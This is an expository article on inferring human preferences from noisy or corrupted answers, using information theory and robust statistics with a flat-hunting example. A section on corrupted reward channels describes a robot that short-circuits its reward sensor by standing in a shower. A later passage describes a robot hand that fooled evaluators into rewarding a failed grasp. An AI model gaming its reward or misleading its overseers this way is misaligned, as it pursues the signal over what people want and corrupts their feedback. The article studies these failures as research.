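# Learning human objectives from corrupted feedback: recoverability and the cost of noisy answers

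## The elicitation problem and the quantities that measure it

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions. Market researchers show shoppers several versions of a product and note which one they pick, software engineers interview the people who will use a program, and developers of AI systems collect human judgements for a model to learn from. In all of these fields, some of the answers are wrong. People misread a question, tap the wrong button or lie, and whoever records the answers sometimes records them wrongly, occasionally on purpose. This raises the questions of whether anyone can still work out what the person wants and how many extra answers that takes.

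The *objective* is what the person wants. In the simplest models, it is one unknown member of a list of $M$ candidates; when wishes vary by degree, it is a point in a continuous space. The *learner* is the person or program that infers the objective from the recorded answers. The *analyst* asks the questions and records the answers, and may also be the learner. *Response corruption* is any difference between the answer the objective implies and the answer the learner receives, whatever the cause.

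### From the objective to the estimate

Suppose a woman is looking for a flat and has ten possible priorities, including a lift, a balcony, a quiet street, a short walk to work and permission to keep a cat. Each one either matters to her or does not, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidate objectives. A letting agent asks her questions, and a website uses the answers to suggest flats. If she answers truthfully and the agent records her answers correctly, ten questions are enough, one for each priority. The first answer leaves 512 candidates, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one.

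Each answer comes out of a chain:

objective → question → human's answer → analyst's record → learner's estimate

Corruption can enter at every step, and a bad question loses information before anyone answers it. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) uses a list of fourteen mistakes that interviewers make when collecting software requirements, including mixing several requirements in a single question. An agent who asks "Do you want a lift and a balcony?" and hears "no" still has three of the four combinations to consider. If he records "no" for both, the record may well be false even though the person answered truthfully. The list also includes accepting an unclear or contradictory answer without asking what the interviewee meant.

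At the next arrow, the person herself can make more than one kind of error. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models human feedback as a channel with two stages, from what the person wants to her judgement, and from her judgement to the feedback she gives. Our flat-hunter might misjudge how much four flights of stairs would bother her and sincerely say that she needs no lift. Or she might judge correctly and tap the wrong box. The learner can't tell these errors apart from a single wrong answer, but asking again is more likely to reveal a mistaken tap.

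The record is a separate link because the analyst's own beliefs can distort it. *LLMREI* (2025), a paper on automating requirements interviews with language models, lists cognitive bias as a known difficulty of these interviews because analysts may unconsciously favour information that agrees with what they already think. For example, an agent convinced that everybody likes a balcony might record "I suppose so" as a yes.

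At the last arrow, the learner may trust the record too much, even if nobody falsifies anything there. Eliminating every candidate that contradicts an answer works when all the answers are truthful. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020) points out that it may eliminate the true candidate once some responses are corrupt. In the flat example, a single false answer removes 512 candidates from the original list, including the true one, and no later answer restores it.

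### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Measuring the damage an error does requires a unit for the information in an answer. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) supplies one, the bit. It treats a message as one item selected from a set of possible messages, and its meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A selection from $M$ equally likely items carries $\log_2 M$ bits. The flat-hunter's objective is one of 1,024, so it carries 10 bits, and a truthful answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question carries 1.

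*Entropy* extends this count to candidates that are not equally likely. In plain words it is the learner's uncertainty about the objective, in bits. Writing $\theta$ for the objective and $P(\theta_i)$ for the probability that the learner gives to candidate $i$,

$$H(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(\theta_i)\,\log_2 P(\theta_i).$$

Entropy reaches its maximum, $\log_2 M$, when the probabilities are equal. If the website knows that nine tenants in ten want a quiet street, that priority contributes 0.469 bits instead of a full bit, and the total falls to about 9.47 bits, assuming the priorities are independent and the other nine are still even bets. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) explains that entropy matches, to within one bit, the average length of the shortest binary code that a recipient can decode as it arrives. A questionnaire with truthful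 yes/no answers is such a code, with the string of answers as the codeword, so entropy is roughly the average number of truthful answers that a well-designed questionnaire needs.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which an answer reduces that uncertainty. If $Y$ is the answer that the learner receives, and $H(\theta \mid Y)$ is the average entropy left over once the learner has seen it, then

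$$I(\theta;Y) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \theta).$$

The two expressions are always equal, and the second is usually easier to compute. Shannon used the term "equivocation" for the uncertainty that remains about what the sender sent.

A *noisy channel* is a rule that gives, for each answer the person's objective implies, the probability of each answer the learner might receive. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, apply the idea to a user who picks her favourite from a small set of alternatives. They write $Z$ for the "true response", the one consistent with her preferences, and $Y$ for the signal that comes back. Their model has three assumptions:

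- The question and the objective together fix $Z$, with no element of chance.
- Once $Z$ is fixed, $Y$ depends neither on the rest of the objective nor on earlier answers.
- Different true responses produce different distributions of $Y$.

Under these assumptions $I(\theta;Y) = I(Z;Y)$, so an answer gives as much information about the objective as about the true response to that question. This is convenient because the right-hand side depends only on the noise and the probability of each response. The second assumption is harder to satisfy, because people presumably make more mistakes when two options seem nearly equal to them, and an opponent who chooses which answers to falsify may well look at the earlier ones first.

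The *capacity* of a channel is the largest mutual information it allows per use:

$$C = \max\, I(Z;Y).$$

In telegraphy, capacity is the most information the channel can convey under any input distribution. The analyst cannot choose the objective, but he does choose the question, and so controls how likely each true response looks in advance. Pallone and colleagues show that a question reaches capacity exactly when these probabilities form an input distribution that achieves this maximum.

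The case that matters most is a yes/no answer that arrives reversed with probability $p$, whichever answer was the true one. Take a question on which the learner considers yes and no equally likely. The received answer is then also equally likely to be yes or no, so $H(Y) = 1$. What remains uncertain about $Y$ when $Z$ is known is only whether a flip occurred, and the entropy of that event is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

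Subtracting gives the capacity, a standard formula that *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) also states for this channel:

$$C = 1 - h(p).$$

When one answer in ten is wrong ($p = 0.1$), the two terms of $h$ are $0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.332$ and $0.9 \times 0.152 = 0.137$. They sum to 0.469, so $C = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. The errors remove almost half of the information each answer would otherwise carry.

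An answer that is right nine times in ten carries less than 0.9 bits, because the learner does not know which answers are wrong. Shannon illustrated this with a source that sends 1,000 binary digits a second, of which one in a hundred arrives wrong. The recipient gets 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because identifying the wrong digits would take another 81 bits a second. If noise makes the received digits independent of the sent ones, half still match by chance, so subtracting errors would give 500 bits a second, even though the recipient could do equally well by tossing a coin. The formula correctly gives $C = 0$ at $p = 1/2$. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019), which studies a learner who searches for a hidden value through noisy queries, has the same quantity in its bounds, written $h(1/2) - h(p)$, and notes that responses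 provide no information at $p = 1/2$. No number of answers is enough when $C = 0$, and when $C$ is positive it sets a lower bound on the number needed.

Capacity is an upper limit, and a poorly chosen question yields much less information. For example, if we ask a tenant about the quiet street, which nine in ten want, over the same channel with $p = 0.1$, the received answer is yes with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The mutual information is $h(0.82) - h(0.1) = 0.211$ bits, less than half of what the evenly balanced question provides.

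Errors at successive links compound. If the flat-hunter gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and the agent independently miswrites one answer in ten, the record is wrong with probability 0.18 (two errors on the same answer cancel) and the capacity drops to 0.320 bits. The website cannot recover the lost information from the same record and would need new answers. This follows from the data processing inequality, which Jeon and Van Roy prove: if $X$ influences $W$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;W) \le I(X;Y)$. A later link can therefore lose information about the objective but cannot add any.

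### How much the learner needs to know

The number of answers a learner needs depends on what it is trying to achieve, and researchers use "having learned an objective" to mean at least three different things.

*Exact recovery* is the strictest. The learner must identify the one true candidate out of $M$ with failure probability at most a chosen $\delta$. The number of answers $n$ this takes is the *sample complexity*. If the agent asks each of the ten questions once and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the website gets the whole list right with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%.

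*Recovery within a tolerance* lets the estimate be slightly off. Machine learning calls this "probably approximately correct": with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most $\epsilon$. If the website may get one priority wrong, the same ten noisy answers succeed about 74% of the time. The learner also needs less information. The amount it needs is given by the *rate-distortion function*, which Jeon and Van Roy define as the smallest mutual information between the objective and any approximation to it that stays within the permitted error. (They measure error by how much worse predictions are when made from the approximation instead of the objective; counting wrong priorities is a cruder measure that suits the flat example.) Eleven of the 1024 possible lists are within one mistake of any given list, counting the list itself, so the requirement drops from 10 bits to $\log_2(1024/11)$,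 about 6.5. For an objective in a continuous space, a tolerance is unavoidable, since no finite string of yes/no answers can single out a point from a continuum.

The third goal is *knowing enough to choose well*. Suppose only two flats are on the market, identical except that one has a balcony and no lift and the other has a lift and no balcony. Suppose also that she gives both features equal weight when she wants them. The first flat is then better under 256 of the 1,024 objectives, the second is better under another 256, and the two are equally good under the remaining 512. Learning which of these groups she belongs to provides 1.5 bits of information. If the website asks two questions over the noisy channel with $p = 0.1$ and tosses a coin whenever the answers leave a tie, then 95% of the time it makes a choice she has no reason to regret.

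*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) formalises this grouping. Two goals fall into the same *behaviour class* if they lead a person to act identically in every situation she can reach, so an observer of her actions can learn about the class but cannot distinguish the goals within it. The information that behaviour reveals about a goal can therefore never exceed the entropy of the class. Someone who watched our flat-hunter choose only between these two flats would never find out about the cat. This doesn't matter to a website that has only these two flats to offer, but it will matter if a third flat that bans pets comes up next week. An estimate of her goal that is good enough for choosing among one set of options can fail on the next.

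The goals are still partly related. Pallone and colleagues also study misclassification error, which measures the learner's mistakes about what the user prefers. In their setting, even the best sequence of questions cannot reduce that error below a bound that increases linearly with the remaining entropy.

### Where the wrong answers come from

The capacity formula $1 - h(p)$ assumes *independent response noise*, in which each answer is wrong by chance, independently of the others. Someone filling in the flat questionnaire on a crowded bus roughly fits this description. Researchers look for such noise by asking the same question twice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports a survey in which the same people judged, in ten sessions over two weeks, which patient should receive the only available kidney. Only the order of presentation changed between sessions. *Moral Change or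 Noise?* (2025) describes a larger follow-up with 1,410 participants (1,227 after attention checks), five sessions and six scenarios repeated in every session.

Repeating a question is a useful test, but it does not measure $p$ directly. A person who later answers differently may have changed her mind, as the second title suggests, in which case the objective has changed and neither answer was an error. Repetition also fails to detect a *persistent error*, where the person gives the same wrong answer each time.

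A *budgeted adversary* chooses which answers to falsify, up to a limit of $k$ answers or a fraction $\rho$ of them. For example, the flat-hunter leaves her phone unlocked, and her future flatmate changes two of her ten answers so that the website will favour flats near his office. Random errors at $p = 0.2$ would also make two of the ten answers wrong on average, but they could fall anywhere in the list, whereas the flatmate changes the answers that help him most.

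The *adversarial analyst* controls both the questions and the record of the answers. Suppose a letting agent wants to fill a flat that has a good balcony but is on a noisy street. He can write down a yes when his client said no, or he can record the answers accurately but ask only about balconies.

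## Which corruptions still allow recovery

If a letting agent asks only about balconies, two clients who differ only over street noise will give him the same answers. He won't be able to tell them apart, however often he asks and however accurately he records their replies. A complete questionnaire can fail in the same way if some of the answers are wrong, because the errors may make one client's answers identical to another's.

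### The criterion

Write $P(y \mid \theta, x)$ for the probability that the learner receives answer $y$ when the objective is $\theta$ and the analyst asks question $x$. The learner can tell $\theta$ from $\theta'$ only if

$$P(\cdot \mid \theta, x) \neq P(\cdot \mid \theta', x) \quad \text{for at least one permitted question } x.$$

To see why, suppose the two distributions agree on every question. Any method for choosing between the two objectives then picks $\theta$ with the same probability $a$ whichever objective is true, because the answers have the same distribution in both cases. The method is wrong with probability $1-a$ if $\theta$ is true and with probability $a$ if $\theta'$ is true. One of these is at least 1/2, so no method has a lower worst-case error probability than a coin toss.

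Conversely, suppose there are finitely many candidates and every answer is an independent draw. If each pair of candidates differs on at least one question, the learner can recover the objective by asking those questions enough times. The number of times needed depends on the capacity.

The learner usually doesn't know exactly how the answers go wrong, so it has to consider each objective together with each kind of corruption that might be present. It can recover the true objective only if no other objective, under any corruption it considers possible, would produce the same distributions of answers. An assumption about the errors is useful if it rules out corruptions that would make another objective produce those distributions.

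### Random flips

If a yes/no answer is reversed with a known probability $p$, the objective is recoverable unless $p = 1/2$. A true yes arrives as a yes with probability $1-p$, and a true no arrives as a yes with probability $p$. These probabilities are equal only when $p = 1/2$. Even when $p = 0.9$, the learner can reverse every answer it receives, which leaves an error rate of 0.1.

If $p$ is unknown, however, an objective with flip probability $p$ always produces the same pattern of answers as its opposite with flip probability $1-p$. For example, suppose one woman wants a lift and a quiet street but none of the other eight things on the list, and another wants those eight but neither of the first two. If the first woman's answers flip with probability 0.1 and the second's with probability 0.9, the website receives "yes" to the lift question 90% of the time from both, and "yes" to the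 balcony question 10% of the time from both.

The usual remedy is to assume that $p$ is below 1/2, meaning that people are right more often than wrong. The learner then doesn't need to know $p$ in advance. It takes the majority answer to each repeated question and estimates $p$ from the share of minority answers.

A single question with a known answer would also be enough. If the agent asks his client whether she is looking for a flat at all and the record shows "no" nine times in ten, the website can detect that the answers are being reversed. This works because the same $p$ applies to every question, which is also why only exactly opposite objectives can be confused. If two objectives imply the same answer to a question, they produce the same distribution of recorded answers to it only if they have the same $p$. Any question on which they differ will then separate them, unless $p = 1/2$.

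Error rates that vary from question to question remove this protection. As long as every rate is below 1/2, the majority answer to each question still converges on the truth. But suppose that a rate may exceed 1/2 and the learner doesn't know where. A tenant who fears that the agent will talk to the landlord could well deny wanting to keep a cat more often than she admits it:

| Objective | Question | True answer | Flip rate | Share of "yes" received |
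|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift and cat | Lift? | yes | 0.1 | 90% |
| Lift and cat | Cat? | yes | 0.8 | 20% |
| Lift, no cat | Lift? | yes | 0.1 | 90% |
| Lift, no cat | Cat? | no | 0.2 | 20% |

The control question doesn't help here, because a client who answers reliably about lifts may still answer falsely about cats. Knowing the error rates for the cat question itself would help, even if clients who want a cat usually deny it. If these clients are known to deny it 80% of the time, and other clients to falsely claim they want a cat 2% of the time, then the expected share of "yes" answers is 20% from the first group and 2% from the second. With enough fresh answers, the website can tell the two groups apart.

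### Errors that come back

Everything so far assumes that a person's errors are independent from one answer to the next. A woman who has wrongly convinced herself that she doesn't mind stairs will repeat the same error each time, so asking her again won't correct it.

Wang (2026), in *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation*, works out the overhead of such repetition for a program that queries an AI model. Repeating a query always returns the first response under "cached responses", while each call is a new independent draw under "fresh responses". Wang has language models in mind, but the proofs use only the probabilities of the responses, so they also apply to a person whose answers follow either pattern.

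Suppose there are two equally likely objectives and only one question that bears on the difference between them. Let $d$ be the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of answers, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For a yes/no answer, it is just the difference between the two chances of a "yes". Wang proves that with cached responses no strategy can identify the true objective with probability above

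$$\frac{1+d}{2}.$$

With a flip rate of 0.1, $d$ is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the ceiling under persistent errors is 0.9, which the learner reaches with a single answer. With fresh responses, the error falls exponentially in the number of repetitions, and a majority vote over nine answers is wrong less than once in a thousand times. The difference is larger for the full list of ten priorities. The website has a 35% chance of getting the whole list right from one round of questions, and if the errors are persistent, sending the same questionnaire again does not improve that chance.

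Different distributions are not enough for recovery if the learner gets only one draw from them. Equivalently, if we treat the fixed errors as part of what the learner doesn't know, the criterion fails, because a woman who wants a lift and always denies it gives the same answers as a woman who doesn't want one and says so.

New questions can still help. Wang points out that evidence accumulates across distinct informative queries even if the response to each is cached. The agent might ask whether his client wants a lift, whether she would take a fourth-floor flat without one, and whether she would mind carrying her shopping upstairs. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being persistently wrong, the majority of the three is right about 97% of the time. But independence is doubtful, because someone who underestimates how much stairs bother her will probably get all three wrong.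 The agent would learn more by watching her reaction after she climbs to the fourth floor.

### A contaminated fraction

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly bad data, often assumes much less about the errors. In Huber's contamination model, each answer comes with probability $1-\varepsilon$ from the distribution $P_\theta$ that the objective implies, and with probability $\varepsilon$ from some other distribution $Q$, which can be anything. (If people answer with some natural variability, that variability is already in $P_\theta$.)

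Some objectives then remain inseparable at any sample size. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) gives the threshold: no learner can distinguish two distributions whose total variation distance is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The derivation is short. For $\theta'$ to imitate $\theta$, there must be contaminating distributions $Q$ and $Q'$ with

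$$(1-\varepsilon)P_\theta + \varepsilon Q = (1-\varepsilon)P_{\theta'} + \varepsilon Q',$$

which rearranges to

$$\varepsilon(Q - Q') = (1-\varepsilon)(P_{\theta'} - P_\theta).$$

Add up both sides over the answers that are likelier under $\theta'$. The right-hand side comes to $(1-\varepsilon)d$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between $P_\theta$ and $P_{\theta'}$, and the left-hand side can be at most $\varepsilon$. Imitation therefore requires $(1-\varepsilon)d \le \varepsilon$, or

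$$d \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

When this holds, suitable distributions exist. $Q$ adds probability to the answers that are more likely under $\theta'$ than under $\theta$, $Q'$ adds probability to those that are more likely under $\theta$, and both distribute any remaining probability in the same way.

For example, suppose the website repeatedly offers a choice between a flat with a balcony and one with a bigger kitchen. A woman who leans slightly towards balconies picks the first flat 55% of the time, and one who leans the other way picks it 45% of the time, so $d = 0.1$. Corrupting one answer in eleven, about 9%, is enough to hide the difference. In the first case, the genuine answers contribute $\frac{10}{11} \times 0.55 = 0.5$ to the share of balcony choices, and all the false answers go to the kitchen. In the second case, they contribute about 0.41, and all the false answers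 go to the balcony. The website receives an even split from both women, so collecting more answers would not help it tell them apart. If the genuine answers were instead direct and always truthful, $d$ would be 1, and 9% contamination would not hide the difference, because that would require half of the answers to be bad.

Above the threshold, the learner can tell $\theta$ from $\theta'$ by counting how often it receives an answer from $A$, the set of answers that are more likely under $\theta$ than under $\theta'$. If $\theta$ is true, the long-run frequency of $A$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)P_\theta(A)$, and if $\theta'$ is true, it is at most $(1-\varepsilon)P_{\theta'}(A) + \varepsilon$. The first bound is larger than the second exactly when $d$ exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) contains a similar result for corruption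 that may also suppress genuine answers, so the received distribution can be anything within total variation distance $\xi$ of the true one. A test based on frequencies then works if the two original distributions are more than $2\xi$ apart, and its error probability falls exponentially in the number of answers. Neither result covers an opponent who reads all the answers before deciding which to falsify.

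For objectives in a continuous space, contamination sets a minimum error. When the unknown is the mean of a normal distribution in $m$ dimensions, *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* shows that the squared error cannot in general shrink faster than the larger of $m/n$ and $\varepsilon^2$, up to a constant factor. More answers reduce only the first term. If we ignore the constants, with ten dimensions and 5% contamination the second term becomes the larger one after about 4,000 observations.

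The share of bad answers may also vary by source. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study data in which each item has its own known probability of being an arbitrary outlier. They note that estimation is in general impossible if all of these probabilities are 1/2 or more. The learner could reverse flipped answers when the flip rate was known to be above 1/2, but arbitrary outliers follow no rule that it could reverse. They also cite earlier work in which a small clean sample makes estimation possible even though most of the remaining data may be bad. The website might get such a sample by sending someone to a dozen viewings.

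### Corrupted rewards and cross-checking

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study corrupted feedback in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The reward stands in for what the program's designers want, but the program may observe it wrongly. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In their model, each state of the world has a fixed rule that turns the true reward into the observed one, so the robot gets the same false reading every time it returns to the shower.

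Their first theorem assumes nothing about these rules. If every true reward function and every corruption rule is possible, then every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst strategy. Regret is how much less true reward the agent gets than one that knew the true reward function from the start. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so for each world with true reward $R$ there is another with true reward $1-R$, in which the corruption is inverted to match. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so it can do better in one only by doing worse in the other. This is the same ambiguity as between $p$ and $1-p$. A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead cannot tell whether the cake reading is the false one.

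That theorem allows extreme amounts of corruption, but limiting the corruption is not enough to solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues assume that the number of corrupt states is limited, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They show that even under these generous assumptions, a Bayesian agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can do almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, its average regret per step can approach 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, and the proof needs only two of them to be corrupt. The agent observes each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never sees evidence that contradicts a false reading.

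An agent can recover the true rewards despite some corruption if it can observe each reward from enough different states. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room distorts readings. If the agent reads 0 for the kitchen while in the kitchen and 1 for the shower while in the shower, it can rule out only one of the four possible reward functions, the one that would make both readings false. But if it can read both rewards from each room and gets "kitchen 0, shower 1" in both, those must be the true rewards, since any alternative would require both rooms to be corrupt. In general, if at most $k$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of every state that it can observe either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2k$ different states. In the second case, the majority of readings must be correct.

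The flat-hunter's website could apply the same rule to sources of information. If at most one source is wrong about the lift, the website needs three, such as her own answer, her sister's opinion and the flats she has applied for. But if her sister is just repeating what the flat-hunter said at dinner, a single misjudgement makes two of the three sources wrong, so the majority is wrong. Everitt and colleagues consider their limit on corrupt states natural for faulty sensors, but think that irrational humans are probably better analysed under other assumptions.

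### Telling wishes from irrationality

An irrational person's biases distort how she acts on her objective, so every source of feedback based on her behaviour may share the same distortion. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$, which is what she wants, and a planner $F$, which turns $R$ into behaviour and contains all her biases. The learner observes only her behaviour, $F(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows exactly how she behaves in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

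Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The proof, which they call trivial, is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. For example, a woman who rents a flat with a balcony on a noisy street may love balconies, or she may hate both balconies and noise and be terrible at choosing flats.

Preferring simple explanations is not enough to rule out the second one, silly as it seems, and the main part of the paper shows why. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and consider some degenerate explanations. In one, the woman wants nothing and behaves as she does regardless. In another, she wants to take each action at the moment she takes it, so she is never mistaken. They prove that the length of such explanations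 is within a small constant of the shortest possible, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. This condition matters because one can always invent a language in which the true explanation is short.

They also prove that the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one. It reverses all of the person's wishes and combines them with a planner that pursues the opposite of what she wants, so it predicts the same behaviour. Simplicity therefore can't be used to choose between the two explanations.

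The claim that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones has weaker support, because the paper states it as a conjecture and argues for it from examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the sizes of such effects for all her biases. The conjecture is plausible, but proving it would require a formal definition of a "reasonable" explanation, and the paper points out that such a definition would probably solve the original problem. Even without the conjecture, simplicity fails to distinguish a person's wishes from their opposites.

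The solution is to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that nobody can deduce from observation alone. The assumption that $p$ is below 1/2 is one example. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree on who is being irrational. Asking the woman directly still requires them, because answering a question is also behaviour, and the learner has to assume that she usually knows what she wants and says it.

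### Uncertain decisions and mistaken beliefs

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) makes more specific assumptions about how people decide. It studies a person who makes yes/no decisions without knowing which choice is right, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of $c$ and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of $1-c$. The learner's task is to find $c$. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$, so if the doctor follows it, the learner can find $c$ by observing decisions at many probabilities and locating the point where the doctor switches.

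If every case is clear, the doctor treats all the patients who are having a heart attack and none of the others, for any $c$ between 0 and 1. The criterion fails, and Laidlaw and Russell show that no amount of data can then determine $c$ reliably. The doctor's decisions in doubtful cases are what reveal $c$. Similarly, everyone who dislikes noise will turn down a flat above a nightclub, but a woman who applies for flats with a 70% chance of being quiet and skips those with a 50% chance shows roughly how much she values quiet.

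The result extends to some people who decide badly. The doctor might use only blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows this, it can still recover $c$ under a mild technical condition. If it knows only that the doctor ignores some of the information, recovery requires more observations and an additional smoothness condition. The result assumes that the doctor makes the best use of whatever information he considers and that the learner knows how symptoms relate to heart attacks, so it does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Laidlaw and Russell also show that if the learner knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal, it may be unable to recover $c$ even from unlimited data.

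Sometimes people decide sensibly but are wrong about the facts. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging it from video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had succeeded. Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback as a response to what the person believed had happened. If an evaluator approved because she thought the hand was holding the ball, a learner with access to that belief can treat her approval as good evidence that she likes grasping.

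In their model, a person assigns a value to each feature, and her rating is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly she believes each feature to be present. The learner knows her beliefs and solves for the values. Which values remain ambiguous depends on which beliefs occur together. Suppose every photograph of a balcony also makes the flat-hunter believe that the flat is sunny, and she gives all such flats a 4. The balcony could be worth 3 and the sun 1, or the other way round. This matters only if some real flats have a balcony but no sun, because the website cannot determine from her ratings whether such a balcony is worth 3 or 1. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the beliefs she forms linearly span all the combinations of features that can really occur.

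Nobody has an exact model of another person's beliefs, but the paper shows that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. The paper is theoretical, and its suggestion to build such models from large AI models is preliminary.

### What disagreement can reveal

When many people answer the same question, their answers usually disagree, and it is tempting to treat the minority as errors. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what a learner can conclude if the answers are anonymous and everyone has to choose one of two options. Imagine that a landlord asks his tenants whether they would rather have a roof garden or a bicycle store, and the result is an even split. At least three different situations would produce it:

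- Each tenant wavers, and might answer differently tomorrow.
- Half of them firmly want the garden and half firmly want the bicycle store.
- None of them has a preference, and they tick a box at random because the form requires it.

In the first case, the landlord can average the answers. In the second, he should look for a way to satisfy both groups, and in the third, he should ask a different question. But the answers have the same distribution in all three cases, so by the criterion he cannot determine which case he is in, however he analyzes them.

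Saravanan and colleagues describe the possibilities with three numbers. The average preference $\mu$ runs from $-1$ to $1$, the persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance between people's stable leanings, and $\alpha$ is the share of responses that are really neither option. Anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$ and nothing else. The other two can take any values that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

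Even with a 70% majority for the garden ($\mu = 0.4$), persistent disagreement could be anywhere from zero to $\tau = 0.84$, and up to 60% of the responses could be forced.

Two changes to the survey provide the missing information. Allowing people to abstain reveals $\alpha$ directly. Asking the same person twice reveals $\tau$, because two different people disagree more often than one person disagrees with himself, by exactly $\tau/2$. For example, if the tenants are firmly split, two random tenants disagree half the time and a single tenant never disagrees with himself, so $\tau = 1$. In simulations with three kinds of question designed to produce matching forced-choice answers, a rule based on those answers alone chose the right response at close to chance level, while one that also used repeats and abstentions chose reliably. The simulated data came directly from the proofs, so the simulations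 confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about real annotators.

The method also assumes that only a person's stable leaning links her two answers. People who remember what they ticked last time will tick it again. If all the tenants did this, the landlord would find $\tau = 1$ and conclude that they were firmly divided, even if each had tossed a coin the first time. Waiting a few days before asking again makes this less likely, but it also gives people time to change their minds.

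## The capacity lower bound on the number of answers

A recoverable objective may still take more questions than a person is willing to answer. The flat-hunter's list is one of 1,024, so identifying it takes 10 bits, and an answer that is wrong one time in ten carries at most 0.531 bits about it. Dividing 10 by 0.531 suggests that the website needs at least 19 answers. To prove this bound, we have to show that $n$ answers never carry more than $nC$ bits, even if each question depends on the earlier answers, and that a learner with too little information must make mistakes.

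### Adding up the answers

Call the received answers $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$. The chain rule for mutual information splits what they reveal about the objective into one contribution per answer:

$$I(\theta; Y_1,\dots,Y_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\theta; Y_i \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1}).$$

Each term is the information that answer $i$ adds to the earlier ones, and it is a difference of two entropies:

$$H(Y_i \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1}) - H(Y_i \mid \theta, Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1}).$$

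The first entropy is at most 1 bit because the answer is either yes or no. The second is conditioned on the objective and all the earlier answers. If the agent follows a fixed rule for choosing questions, these determine the next question and its true answer. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the answer is flipped, which has entropy $h(p)$. So each term is at most $1 - h(p) = C$, and the sum is at most $nC$.

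*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives a general version of the bound for any answer format. This version requires each answer to depend on the objective and the history only through the true response to the current question.

The agent might also pick questions at random. *Noisy group testing via spatial coupling* (2024), which uses a similar argument for tests on pooled samples, treats all the random choices as a single draw that is independent of the unknown. Given that draw, the rule for picking questions is again fixed, so the limit of $nC$ holds for every draw and therefore on average.

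### Why earlier answers do not raise the capacity

Earlier answers help the agent find the best question, but they cannot raise the information it gets from an answer above $C$, which is already the information from the best possible question. For example, after one "yes" about the lift, the website puts the probability that she wants one at 90%. Asking about the lift again would add only 0.211 bits, while asking about the balcony for the first time would add 0.531. Pallone and colleagues prove that the history matters only because it changes how likely each true response looks just before the question.

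In communication engineering, this result is the theorem that feedback does not increase the capacity of a memoryless channel, meaning one whose errors are independent. The sender knows the message and sees what the receiver gets, so he can respond to errors. *Converse Techniques for Identification via Channels* (2024) credits Jacob Wolfowitz with proving that even this sender cannot exceed $C$. The letting agent is in a weaker position because, as Scarlett and Cevher note, someone who chooses questions usually doesn't know the thing he is asking about.

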